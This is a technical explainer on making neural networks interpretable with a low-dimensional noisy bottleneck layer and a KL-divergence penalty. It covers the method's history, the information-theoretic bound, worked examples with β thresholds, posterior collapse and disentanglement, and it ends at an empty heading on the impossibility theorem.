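# Making a neural network easier to interpret with a low-dimensional bottleneck layer and a KL-divergence penalty

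## What is a bottleneck layer with a KL penalty, and why would one add it?

A bottleneck layer is a neural network layer with only a few dimensions, through which all the information used for a prediction must pass. In the version described here, the network also adds random noise to each dimension, and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty during training penalizes the information that gets through the noise. Researchers add such a layer to learn what a network's predictions depend on. If the second half of a network receives only three numbers about each case, a person can plot them, vary them one at a time and try to name each one.

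A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple function to it and passes on a single number, its activation. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. An ordinary network that estimates house prices from photographs usually has no hidden unit whose activation rises with the size of the garden. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce the prediction error, and since the next layer can compute any weighted sum of the units, the network can predict equally well whether garden size is spread over forty units or held in one.

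The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers have repeatedly found widespread polysemantic neurons, units that activate for several seemingly unrelated concepts. One proposed cause is crowding. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, explains that a layer with n dimensions can represent many more than n features. The features then have to share units. But crowding can't explain every case. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity, and that even neatly separated features produce them if their directions lie at an angle to the units. So adding capacity does not by itself make a network's units interpretable.

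### The parts of the layer

A bottleneck layer divides the network in two. The encoder is everything before the layer and the decoder is everything after it. Imagine an estate agent who visits a house and telephones a colleague, who has to name a price without ever seeing the place. The agent is the encoder, the colleague is the decoder, and the agent may pass on only a handful of numbers. Each of those numbers is a latent variable, or latent: one dimension of the bottleneck layer. Anyone who listens in on the call hears everything about this particular house that the valuation rests on. (The colleague's general knowledge of the market is not in the call. In a network, the counterpart of that knowledge sits in the decoder's weights.)

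Using only a few dimensions would not by itself limit the call very much. An exact decimal number can have any number of digits, so an ingenious agent could encode descriptions of the garden, the roof and the kitchen in a single number. Noise prevents this by making the later digits unreadable.

The noise usually follows a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which most values lie near the average and few lie far from it, as with the heights of adult women. Its mean and standard deviation define the curve. The standard deviation is the typical distance from the mean, and its square is the variance. For each input, the encoder computes a mean and a standard deviation for every latent. The network then draws a random value from that Gaussian and passes it to the decoder. If two houses have means that are far apart compared with the noise, the decoder can produce different prices for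 them. If every house gets the same mean and standard deviation, the decoder receives only noise from that latent and learns nothing about the house from it.

The KL penalty measures how far the encoder has moved from that last, empty case. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For example, suppose it rains in a town on half of all days. A forecast of 50% matches this long-run record, so its KL divergence from the record is zero, and someone who knows the record learns nothing from it. A forecast of 90% has a divergence of about 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits (nats and bits are units of information). In the bottleneck layer, the standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, corresponds to the long-run record, and the distribution that the encoder produces for a particular input corresponds to the forecast.

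Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on half of the days and 10% on the other half, and the forecasts are accurate, the mutual information between forecast and rain is the average divergence, again 0.37 nats. The mutual information between rain and a coin toss is zero.

With these pieces the training loss, the number that training tries to make small, is easy to state:

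loss = prediction error + β × KL penalty

Whoever trains the network chooses the penalty weight, β. Carrying information in a latent raises the penalty, so training moves a latent away from the standard Gaussian only where doing so reduces prediction error by more than β times the rise in the penalty. At β = 0, carrying information adds nothing to the loss. When β is very large, no improvement in prediction is enough to offset the penalty, and the network gives the same prediction for every input, apart from noise.

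### Building a readable network or explaining an ordinary one

*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) calls an interpretability method intrinsic if it involves designing a model to be understandable, and post-hoc if it involves analysing an already trained model. Adding a bottleneck layer is an intrinsic method.

LIME and SHAP, two widely used post-hoc tools, produce explanations that are separate from the network. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the network near a single prediction, while SHAP divides a prediction into contributions from each input feature. *Interpretable EEG Microstate Discovery via Variational Deep Embedding* (2026), which applies an intrinsic approach to brain recordings, objects that neither tool guarantees an explanation faithful to the network's own reasoning. Intrinsic designs aim to avoid this problem by making the explanation "inseparable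 from the computation itself", as the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) puts it. The estate agent's call is an explanation of this kind, because the colleague works out the price from it.

Post-hoc methods have worked better than this objection might suggest. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, uses dictionary learning to look for meaningful directions that span multiple units. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many of the features found this way are substantially more specific than single neurons, and researchers have shown that some of them causally influence the model's behaviour. Post-hoc methods also work on existing networks, whereas a bottleneck normally has to be in place before training starts.

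The constraint can also reduce performance. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, finds that models with built-in transparency typically do worse than unconstrained ones on large and complex tasks, but *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* cites recent sparse and modular designs that stay competitive at scale. Both surveys generalise over many designs, most of them quite unlike a noisy layer of three latents, so neither settles how much this particular constraint reduces performance.

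A bottleneck layer with a KL penalty is easy to confuse with a concept bottleneck model. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts in advance ("has a garden", "needs a new roof") and train the network to predict them before it makes its final prediction. In the layer described here, training determines what each latent represents, and a person has to work that out afterwards. The method therefore still requires some interpretation after training, but only of a few latents.

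### Where the method came from

Nobody invented the layer in one go, and most of the people who contributed a part were not trying to make networks readable.

Narrow hidden layers predate the KL penalty. By the late 1980s several groups had noticed that a network sometimes generalises better to new examples if one hidden layer has far fewer units than the layers before it. *Distributed bottlenecks for improved generalization in back-propagation networks* (Kruschke, 1989) analysed why. A narrow layer discards some dimensions of variation in its input, and the network generalises completely over those dimensions because changes along them cannot affect the output. This is still the core of the idea. Kruschke's own proposal, however, moved away from readable units. He worried that a layer of very few units is sensitive to noise and damage, since each unit must be very precise, so he designed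 a training rule that kept many units but squeezed their joint activity into a few dimensions. The later method, which adds the KL penalty, instead uses few units and deliberately adds noise to them.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, defined what a bottleneck should keep. Compression requires a way to decide which details matter, a question that information theorists had deliberately left aside. The paper's method is to choose a second variable and treat information as relevant if it helps to predict that variable. For example, a recording of speech contains far more information than its transcript. If the transcript is the second variable, the relevant part of the recording is whatever helps to predict the words. A different part is relevant if the second variable is the speaker's identity. The information bottleneck is the code that keeps as much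 information as possible about the second variable while keeping as little as possible about the original signal. The paper gave exact equations for this trade-off, but solving them was practical only in special cases, such as data that fall into a limited number of discrete categories.

The noisy Gaussian layer comes from the variational autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed version. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) had the encoder output a mean and a standard deviation for each latent, and trained on the sum of a reconstruction error and a KL term, with the standard Gaussian as the reference. They also popularised a way to make such a layer trainable. The network draws a noise value from the standard Gaussian, multiplies it by the standard deviation and adds the mean, rather than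 drawing the latent directly from its own Gaussian. Because the noise doesn't depend on the mean or standard deviation, the usual training algorithm can adjust both along with the rest of the network. Kingma and Welling wanted efficient statistical inference and paid little attention to interpretability.

In the variational autoencoder, the KL term has a fixed weight of 1. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, made this weight, β, adjustable and trained a network with ten latents on 737,280 small images of hearts, ovals and squares. At β = 4, two latents came to encode the shape's horizontal and vertical position, one its size and two its rotation. The other five fell back to the standard Gaussian and carried no information about the image. At β = 0, no latent in the same kind of network matched any single property. A year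 later, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, extended the method to photographs of faces and images of chairs, and gave it its common name. They argued for values of β above 1 but acknowledged that the stronger penalty can blur the reconstructions.

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, joined the two lines of work. They showed that training a network with a noisy Gaussian layer on prediction error plus β times a KL penalty approximately solves the problem Tishby and colleagues posed, even for images and other high-dimensional data. (They credit Chalk and colleagues with deriving the same bound independently, and Achille and Soatto with deriving a closely related one at about the same time.) The variational autoencoder is a special case in which the network predicts its own input and β equals 1. The two papers use β differently.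 Tishby and colleagues use it to weight the information worth keeping, so a large β means a detailed code, while Alemi and colleagues use it to weight the information from the input, so a large β means strong compression. The loss given above follows Alemi and colleagues' convention.

Alemi and colleagues wanted networks that generalise well and resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to cause a mistake. They were not aiming for readability either. Their network misclassified 1.13% of test images of handwritten digits, against 1.38% for a plain network, but its bottleneck had 256 latents, far too many for anyone to name. They also trained a version with two latents so that they could plot them, but it classified less accurately.

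### Reconstructing the input and predicting something else

A variational autoencoder and the network of Alemi and colleagues have nearly the same middle layer, but the autoencoder reconstructs its input, while the other network predicts something else from it, such as which digit an image shows. This difference matters a great deal for interpretation.

Suppose the estate agent's colleague had to paint a picture of the house instead of pricing it. The agent would have to mention the colour of the curtains, and somebody listening to the call would learn a lot about the house but very little about what drives its price. Similarly, an autoencoder's latents summarise whatever accounts for most of the variation in the data, whether or not it matters for any question a person cares about. When the decoder only has to produce a price, describing the curtains increases the KL penalty without improving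 the prediction, so the penalty pushes that information out of the bottleneck.

Physicists were among the first to build on this. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018) describes SciNet, a network modeled on a physicist who observes an experiment, writes down a compact description and later answers questions from the description alone. Its encoder receives the observations, and its decoder receives the latents and a question. The latents need to hold only the information needed to answer the questions.

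In *Discovering the building blocks of dark matter halo density profiles*, Lucie-Smith, Peiris and colleagues (2022) took the design from toy problems to a case where nobody knew the right variables in advance. A halo is a clump of dark matter held together by gravity, and its density profile gives the average density at each distance from the centre. The encoder receives a cube of simulated matter with 131 cells along each side, or more than two million numbers. The decoder receives a few latents and a distance, and only has to return the density at that distance, whereas an autoencoder would have to preserve all the structure in the cube. Two latents were enough to predict the profile accurately out to the conventional edge of the halo.

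The distance, which Lucie-Smith and colleagues call the query, enters after the bottleneck, so the same latents must work for every distance and therefore have to describe the profile as a whole. The decoder then acts like a textbook formula that turns a few parameters and a distance into a density, and the encoder fits the formula's parameters to a particular halo. The researchers argue that without the query, information about the profile would be scattered through the encoder's parameters and the latents would no longer be interpretable.

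The architecture guarantees that if two inputs give the latents the same distributions, they get the same predictions, however different the inputs look. A property of the input can therefore affect the output only if it affects the latents. This guarantee is fairly narrow, and it concerns what this network relies on, which may not be what matters in the world. If the expensive houses in the training photographs happen to have been shot in sunshine, a latent may well encode the weather. The encoder is still an opaque network, so the latents show what information it passed on but not how it computed that information. A single latent can also mix garden size and sunshine, since limiting the amount of information does not obviously separate it into one meaning per dimension.

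## What does the penalty do to the information passing through the layer?

The KL penalty, averaged over the training data, is at least as large as the mutual information between the input and the latents, so training that keeps the penalty low also keeps the information low. The rest of this section describes a single training step, then proves this bound and gives a small example showing the value of β at which a latent stops carrying information.

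### One step of training

A network learns in many small steps. In each one, the training program takes a batch of examples, say a hundred houses with known prices, and changes the weights slightly to lower the loss on that batch. With a bottleneck layer, a step runs as follows:

1. The encoder reads an input and outputs two numbers for each latent, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
2. The program draws a noise value ε from the standard Gaussian for each latent and computes z = μ + σε.
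3. The decoder receives the values of z and makes a prediction.
4. The program computes the loss from the prediction error and from the values of μ and σ.
5. Working backwards from the loss, the program computes how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The rates of change in step 5 make up the gradient. It can pass back through the bottleneck because step 2 computes z from μ, σ and separate noise ε. This technique is called reparameterisation. If ε is 0.5, raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 raises z by 0.005. Kingma and Welling considered an older method of estimating the gradient without reparameterisation, but rejected it because its estimates were too noisy to be practical.

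A single draw of ε gives only a rough estimate of how good a particular μ and σ are, but the errors average out over many examples and steps. Kingma and Welling found one draw per example sufficient with batches of about 100. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls the procedure doubly stochastic because both the batch and the noise are random. After training, averaging predictions over several draws reduces the effect of the noise. Alemi and colleagues used twelve draws, which improved accuracy at intermediate values of β.

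### The loss in full

Written out, the loss is

loss = average over examples of [ −ln q(y | z) + β × Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) ]

The first term is the prediction error. q(y | z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct answer y given z. The term is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. For numerical answers such as prices, researchers often use the squared error instead. If the decoder's output is the centre of a Gaussian with variance 1, −ln q(y | z) equals half the squared error plus a constant.

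The second term is the KL penalty, and the sum Σ runs over the latents. The formula for each latent comes from the definition of KL divergence, which is the average of

ln (density of z under the encoder's Gaussian) − ln (density of z under the standard Gaussian)

over values of z drawn from the encoder's Gaussian. Substituting the two bell curves turns this difference into

½z² − ½ ln σ² − (z − μ)² / 2σ²

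The average of z² is μ² + σ², and the average of (z − μ)² is σ², so the last fraction averages ½. Collecting the terms gives ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). Since this expression is exact, only the prediction error depends on the random draw, which typically makes the gradient less noisy. The total penalty is the sum of one such term per latent, as long as the noise is independent across latents. Kingma and Welling describe this independence as a simplifying choice, and most later networks have kept it.

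With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the encoder's Gaussian is the standard Gaussian and the penalty is 0. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is ½(1 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 2.31 nats (3.33 bits). Of this, 0.5 nats come from the mean and 1.81 from the small standard deviation. Reducing σ by another factor of ten, to 0.01, adds only about 2.30 nats. Moving the mean far from zero raises the penalty more, to 4.5 nats for a mean of 3 even if σ stays at 1. A trained encoder therefore tends to keep its means within a few units of zero and to gain precision by reducing the noise.

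### Why the layer needs both noise and a penalty

Having few dimensions does not by itself limit the information a layer can carry, because one exact number can encode several others. To send 0.527 and 0.084 through a single latent, the encoder can interleave their digits and output 0.502874, and a suitable decoder can then recover both. Wieczorek and Roth (2020), in *On the Difference between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck*, mention the extreme case, in which a latent is an exact copy of the quantity to be predicted and the mutual information between the two is infinite. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, and training is unlikely to find anything as intricate as interleaved digits, but the narrowness of the layer does not rule it out.

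Noise alone is not enough to limit the information either, because the encoder can spread the means so far apart that the noise no longer matters, or shrink σ until there is hardly any noise left. Alemi and colleagues observed that as β approached zero, training drove σ towards zero and the network became almost deterministic.

Spreading the means increases the penalty's ½μ² term, and shrinking σ increases its −ln σ term, which has no upper limit as σ approaches zero. Passing unlimited information would require means infinitely far apart or infinitely small noise, and either would make the penalty infinite.

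### From the penalty to mutual information

The relation between the penalty and the information is exact. It involves three distributions:

- q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for one particular input x.
- q(z) is the overall distribution of the latents, the average of q(z | x) over all inputs. A histogram of z over the whole dataset would approximate it.
- p(z) is the standard Gaussian.

The penalty for one input is the average of ln [q(z | x) / p(z)]. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm splits it in two:

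ln [q(z | x) / p(z)] = ln [q(z | x) / q(z)] + ln [q(z) / p(z)]

Now average both sides over all inputs and all draws of the noise. The first term on the right becomes the mutual information between the input and the latents. The second becomes the KL divergence of the latents' overall distribution from the standard Gaussian. So

average KL penalty = mutual information + mismatch

A KL divergence is never negative, so the mismatch is at least zero and the penalty is an upper bound on the information.

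The rain forecasts from earlier help explain the extra term. There, the mutual information was the average divergence of the forecasts from the town's true long-run record. In the bottleneck layer, the true record is q(z), but the penalty compares each input's distribution, which corresponds to a forecast, with the standard Gaussian, which is only an assumed record. The extra term is the amount by which the average divergence increases when the Gaussian differs from q(z).

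Three cases with almost the same penalty show how much the mismatch can matter.

| What the encoder does (σ = 0.1 throughout) | Average penalty (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Mismatch (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input gets μ = 1 | 2.31 | 0 | 2.31 |
| Half of the inputs get μ = 1, half get μ = −1 | 2.31 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| The means follow a Gaussian with variance 0.99 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |

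In the first case, the latent carries no information, since its value has the same distribution for every house. Training soon removes this penalty, because moving μ to 0 and σ to 1 lowers it without making any prediction worse. In the second, the latent carries the answer to one yes-or-no question, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. The rest of the penalty arises because the latent's distribution has two narrow spikes and is very different from a standard Gaussian. In the third, the means and the noise combine to form exactly a standard Gaussian, so the penalty equals the information. With several latents, any statistical dependence between them also counts as mismatch, which affects whether each comes to represent a separate factor.

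Alemi and colleagues proved the upper bound for networks that predict something other than their input. They penalise the bound rather than the information itself because q(z) is hard to compute, since it requires an average over every possible input. *Cyclical Annealing Schedule* (2019) derives the full identity line by line and credits it to Hoffman and Johnson (2016). *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) proves a version for grouped data, in which each group has its own reference distribution instead of sharing a single standard Gaussian. Training the reference distribution to fit the latents, as *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) does, can also shrink the mismatch. With a fixed standard Gaussian, only the encoder can adjust.

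The prediction error also bounds information, but from below. It sets a minimum on how much information the latents hold about the answer y, and this minimum rises as the error falls. Minimising the loss thus raises this lower bound while reducing the upper bound on how much information the latents hold about the input.

In Alemi and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, we can compare the bound with the information the task requires. Telling ten equally common digits apart takes ln 10, or 2.30 nats (3.3 bits). In their network with 256 latents, the error rate rose sharply once β exceeded about 0.01, the point at which the mutual information fell below 2.30 nats. The most accurate networks had penalties of 10 to 100 bits, many times what the labels require. Part of the excess could be mismatch and part could be image detail unrelated to which digit is shown, but we can't tell how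 much is due to each from the size of the penalty alone.

### A worked example with two outputs

Consider a network that has to predict two numbers from two inputs, where

y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 0.3 · x₂

and x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians. Both inputs vary equally, but the second has a much smaller effect on what the network has to predict. Let the loss be half the squared error plus β times the KL penalty, and suppose that one latent carries x₁ and the other carries x₂. (Why training might separate them like this is another matter.) The two outputs can then be treated one at a time. Write w for the coefficient, which is 1 for the first output and 0.3 for the second.

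Let s be the share of a latent's variance that is noise, so that σ² = s. The best choice for the mean is μ = √(1 − s) · x, because the latent as a whole then has variance 1 and there is no mismatch. Any other scale would increase the penalty and gain nothing, since the decoder can rescale z for itself. If a share s of the latent is noise, then a share s of the variation in x remains unexplained even with the best possible decoder. The average of half the squared error is therefore ½w²s. In the average penalty all terms but the logarithm cancel, which leaves −½ ln s. Together, each output contributes

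½w²s − ½β ln s

to the loss. A small increase in s raises the first term at the rate ½w² and lowers the second at the rate ½β/s. The loss is lowest where the two rates are equal, at

s = β / w²

The share s cannot exceed 1, so if β is at least w², the best value is s = 1. The latent is then entirely noise, and the decoder predicts the average of y for every input.

| β | Share of x₁ unexplained | Information in latent 1 (nats) | Share of x₂ unexplained | Information in latent 2 (nats) |
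|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.30 | 11% | 1.10 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 1.50 | 56% | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.15 | 100% | 0 |

The second latent stops carrying information when β reaches 0.3² = 0.09, and the first when β reaches 1. Below those thresholds, both outputs have the same amount of unexplained variance, β. Information theorists call this pattern reverse water-filling. One can picture β as a water level and each output as a post whose height is the output's variance, w². The part of each post under water is lost, so an output with variance below β is lost entirely.

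The penalty weakens the signal even through an open latent. At β = 0.05, a rise of 1 in x₂ raises the true y₂ by 0.3 but raises the average prediction by only 0.13. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) contrasts this with using fewer latents. Both a narrower layer and the penalty drop the weakest factors, but only the penalty also shrinks the rest.

The threshold depends on the units of the output. If y₂ were a length, converting it from metres to centimetres would raise w from 0.3 to 30, and the latent would stay open until β = 900. A value of β therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers scaled the outputs and which form of prediction error they used.

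Wang and Ziyin proved the result behind this example for any number of inputs and outputs, assuming that the encoder and decoder are linear (each output is a weighted sum of the inputs) and that σ is the same for every input. They then tested it on small nonlinear networks in which σ could vary with the input. On an artificial regression task with five inputs and five outputs, the theory correctly predicted that the last latent would close at about β = 14. When a network had to reconstruct images of handwritten digits through five latents, the last one closed at about β = 5, and the images became blurrier and more alike as more latents closed. These results are reassuring, but the networks had only two layers on each side, far fewer than the deep networks that scientists use.

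Because the threshold is w², a factor with a hundredth of the effect is shut out at a ten-thousandth of the β. In *Deep learning insights into non-universality in the halo mass function*, Guo, Lucie-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a network with three latents to predict how many dark matter haloes of each mass a universe contains. Their loss was the squared error plus β times the KL penalty. After training, one latent changed the predicted numbers by around 100%, another by around 10% and the last by about 1%. When β was still near 8.5 × 10⁻⁷, the network predicted about as accurately as one with two latents. It matched the accuracy of an unpenalised three-latent network only after β had fallen to 10⁻⁷ and training had continued for thousands more passes through the data. This is consistent with the w² threshold, though the longer training may also have helped.

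### Open and closed latents

An open latent carries information about the input, while a closed one outputs only noise. The easiest way to tell them apart is to compute the average KL penalty for each latent. A closed latent has μ close to 0 and σ close to 1 for every input, so its penalty is close to zero. An open latent has a μ that varies between inputs and a σ that is usually well below 1, so its penalty is larger. In a trained network the penalties often fall into two clearly separated groups, but the mathematics doesn't require a gap. In the example above, the information in the second latent declines smoothly to zero as β approaches 0.09.

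Because the penalty can close latents, a researcher doesn't need to know the right number in advance. They can provide ten and let the penalty close those that don't improve the network's output enough to offset the penalty they add. Kingma and Welling also found that surplus latents did not make their networks overfit, which they attributed to the penalty.

A latent's penalty measures how much information it carries about the input, not how much it affects the prediction. A latent that works as an on-off switch carries at most 0.69 nats but may decide the entire outcome. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations*, using a bottleneck of 512 latents trained for image classification. They treat a low penalty as a sign that a latent holds little useful information for the task, but warn that latents with modest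 penalties can still influence the result. They therefore select latents using both the penalty and how strongly the classification error responds to a small change in each latent.

A relevant factor can have a closed latent if its effect on the loss is too small at the chosen β. For example, the two-output network has only one open latent at β = 0.1, so someone inspecting it might conclude that nothing in the input predicts y₂, even though x₂ determines it completely.

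### Posterior collapse

Sometimes latents carry no information about the input, even though the information they could carry would make the predictions noticeably better. Researchers call this posterior collapse because the encoder's distribution for a given input (the posterior, in Bayesian terms) has collapsed onto the standard Gaussian (the prior). The collapse can be partial, affecting some of the latents, or complete, in which case the network makes the same prediction for every input.

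This name is used for two different failures. In the first, β is so high that the loss is lowest when the latent carries no information about the input. In the second, the loss would be lower if the latent carried some information, but training never finds that solution.

The worked example shows the first failure, which Wang and Ziyin regard as the root of the problem. They argue that the part of the penalty that acts on the means (the ½μ² term) outweighs the gain in prediction. Their evidence is that fixing σ at 1, which removes the other part of the penalty, leaves the thresholds at which the latents close exactly the same. A small enough β always prevents this kind of collapse, but changing the variance of the reference Gaussian does not, because the encoder rescales its means to match. The variance of the decoder's error distribution also matters. If it is large, prediction errors add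 little to the loss, which has the same effect as raising β. Wang and Ziyin add that partial collapse can be desirable, because closing the weakest latents filters out noise.

*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows that collapse can occur in linear variational autoencoders, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, even without the approximation used in training. That approximation is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the quantity a variational autoencoder maximises. In these linear models, it also adds no new false optima in which training could get stuck. These results weaken two earlier explanations, which blamed the approximation or the flexibility of deep networks. Linear networks are about as inflexible as networks can be, so collapse doesn't require flexibility. Either factor could still make collapse worse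 in deep networks, although Lucas and colleagues report that their linear analysis also predicts the behaviour of large nonlinear ones.

There is still disagreement over the role of σ. Wang and Ziyin conclude that letting the network learn σ does not cause collapse. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) claims the opposite for a linear encoder that transmits fewer independent quantities than it has latents. Some latents are certain to collapse if the network learns σ, but there may be no collapsed latents if σ is fixed beforehand. The two findings may well be compatible, because Wang and Ziyin's concerns how much β it takes before information is lost, while the other concerns whether the loss shows up as collapsed latents. Somebody who wants to read the layer would prefer that it did, since a visibly collapsed latent is one fewer to interpret.

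The second failure, in which training misses a better solution, arises because the encoder and decoder depend on each other. If the decoder ignores a latent, changing what the encoder puts into it doesn't affect the prediction error, so the gradient of that error doesn't push the encoder to put information there. If the latent contains only noise, the decoder predicts best by ignoring it. Wang and Ziyin prove that in linear networks, the state in which all weights are zero is either the best solution or a saddle point, where the loss falls in at least one direction and a small random disturbance is enough for training to resume. According to Wang and Ziyin, Dai and colleagues (2020) found that in deep nonlinear networks the corresponding state can be a local minimum, where every small change increases the loss.

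Wang and Ziyin's theory describes the best solutions but not how training reaches them. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) analyzes the training process, again for linear networks. Above a threshold value of β that depends on the data, the collapsed state is stable and every other resting point is unstable, so a better starting point or longer training would not help. Below the threshold, training moves away from the collapsed state, but at a rate that falls to zero as β approaches the threshold. A latent for a weak but useful factor can therefore look closed only because training stopped too soon, which is one reason many researchers vary β during training.

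## Why should each dimension come to stand for one thing?

Training with a KL penalty tends to put factors of unequal importance into separate latents, because this lowers the penalty without making the predictions worse. The effect depends on the noise being independent across latents, and it disappears for equally important factors. Nothing in the loss refers to human concepts, so training may or may not produce latents that a person can name.

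### Few, independent and meaningful

Calling a layer interpretable could mean that it has few open latents, that its latents are statistically independent, or that each latent has a meaning a person recognises. These are separate properties. Suppose the estate agent passes on two numbers, garden size plus the age of the house and garden size minus the age, with size and age both standardised. If size and age are independent Gaussians, the two numbers are too, but neither has an obvious name. Latents can also be meaningful without being independent. Hair length and gender, an example from *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026), are clearly different concepts but statistically dependent.

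The penalty most directly reduces the number of latents the network uses. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, trained autoencoders on images of a single blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. At β = 1, the network encoded the position in four latents, and a small change in a latent sometimes made the dot jump. At β = 150, it used two latents and the dot moved smoothly.

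The penalty also favours independence, through the mismatch between the latents' overall distribution and the standard Gaussian. That mismatch splits into two parts:

mismatch = total correlation + Σ (KL divergence of each latent's overall distribution from the standard Gaussian)

The total correlation measures how far the latents are from being independent, and it is zero only if they are independent. But it applies here to the noisy values z, and researchers usually plot the means μ. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) found that a stronger penalty generally made the noisy values less dependent on one another but the means more dependent. So it is worth measuring the mutual information between latents after training instead of assuming that it is low.

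The formula has no term for what a latent means. Researchers study meaning through disentanglement, the property that each latent corresponds to one independent factor of variation. They can measure disentanglement when they know the factors, for example because they generated the images themselves.

### Why unequal factors end up in separate latents

The earlier worked example had two outputs, y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 0.3 · x₂, and simply assumed that each latent carried one input. Suppose instead that the latents carry mixtures, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The decoder can still recover both inputs by adding and subtracting. Each mixture now matters equally for the prediction, with an effective w² of (1 + 0.09)/2 = 0.545, so the best noise share for both is β/0.545. At β = 0.05, the two arrangements compare as follows:

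| | One input per latent | Mixed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Noise share of latent 1 | 5% | 9% |
| Noise share of latent 2 | 56% | 9% |
| Average of half the squared error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average KL penalty (nats) | 1.79 | 2.39 |

The predictions are equally good, but mixing raises the penalty by 0.60 nats. When each latent carries one input, the encoder can send x₁ precisely and x₂ only roughly. Mixing puts x₁ in both latents, so both need to be fairly precise, and the network sends x₂ far more precisely than is worthwhile.

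Burgess and colleagues proposed this explanation as a hypothesis. They also trained a simplified network on dSprites, the dataset of heart, oval and square images that Higgins and colleagues had used, and raised the permitted KL penalty from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the network encoded only the shape's position. It began to encode size at about 6 nats, followed by the type of shape and its rotation. This confirms that the factors differ in how much they reduce the error, but it doesn't test whether each dimension comes to align with one factor, because the researchers had given the network the true factors already separated.

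In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) held the penalty fixed and asked which arrangement of the latents minimizes the error caused by noise. In their worked example, a decoder with two latents and three outputs, rotating the latents by 45° more than doubles this error. For nonlinear decoders, they proved that the error is smallest when small changes in different latents move the output in directions at right angles to one another. The proof assumes that every latent is either closed or has very little noise, which was a good approximation for at least 90% of training time on all five of their datasets.

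The argument only works if the noise is independent across latents. If the encoder could correlate the noise, it could use mixed latents and still make the noise small along the direction of x₁ and large along that of x₂. Mixing would then not increase the loss. Kingma and Welling had chosen independent noise for simplicity, which is why the title includes "by accident".

Several groups have tested this by allowing correlated noise. When Rolínek and colleagues did so on dSprites, a disentanglement score that runs from 0 to 1 fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder with neither noise nor penalty. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024), which averages five runs on the same images, found that disentanglement rose with β when the noise was independent but showed no such trend when it was correlated. Simon and colleagues used a more flexible noise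 distribution and trained each network from ten random starting points. All five of their measures fell on both datasets, with one dropping from 0.53 to 0.18 on a dataset of coloured 3D shapes. Scores vary a great deal between runs, but independent noise clearly helped in all three studies, though a score of 0.33 is still far from one factor per latent.

### Factors of equal importance

If y₂ were equal to x₂ rather than 0.3 · x₂, mixing would be free. In general, while both latents are open, a 45° mixture raises the penalty by

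ln [ ½ (r + 1/r) ]

where r is the ratio of the two coefficients. At r = 1 this is zero. The standard Gaussian gives no help, because in two dimensions its contour lines are circles, and a circle looks the same after any rotation.

Rolínek and colleagues tested this with a linear network that had to encode and reconstruct points from a square. They varied how much they stretched one side of the square relative to the other.

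| Ratio of importance | Extra penalty for a 45° mixture (nats) | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.51 ± 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 0.017 | 0.76 ± 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.080 | 0.98 ± 0.06 |

The extra penalties come from the formula above, which assumes Gaussian inputs, so they are approximate for points from a square. With equal sides, four restarts gave four differently rotated versions of the square. A side ratio of 1.5 was enough to align the latents with the sides almost every time. The required ratio could be quite different in deep networks on real data.

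Even when the latents separate, they separate by importance. The procedure resembles principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If large houses tend to have large gardens, the most important direction may well be a blend of house size and garden size. A person might call it "overall size", or might find no good name for it.

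### The impossibility theorem

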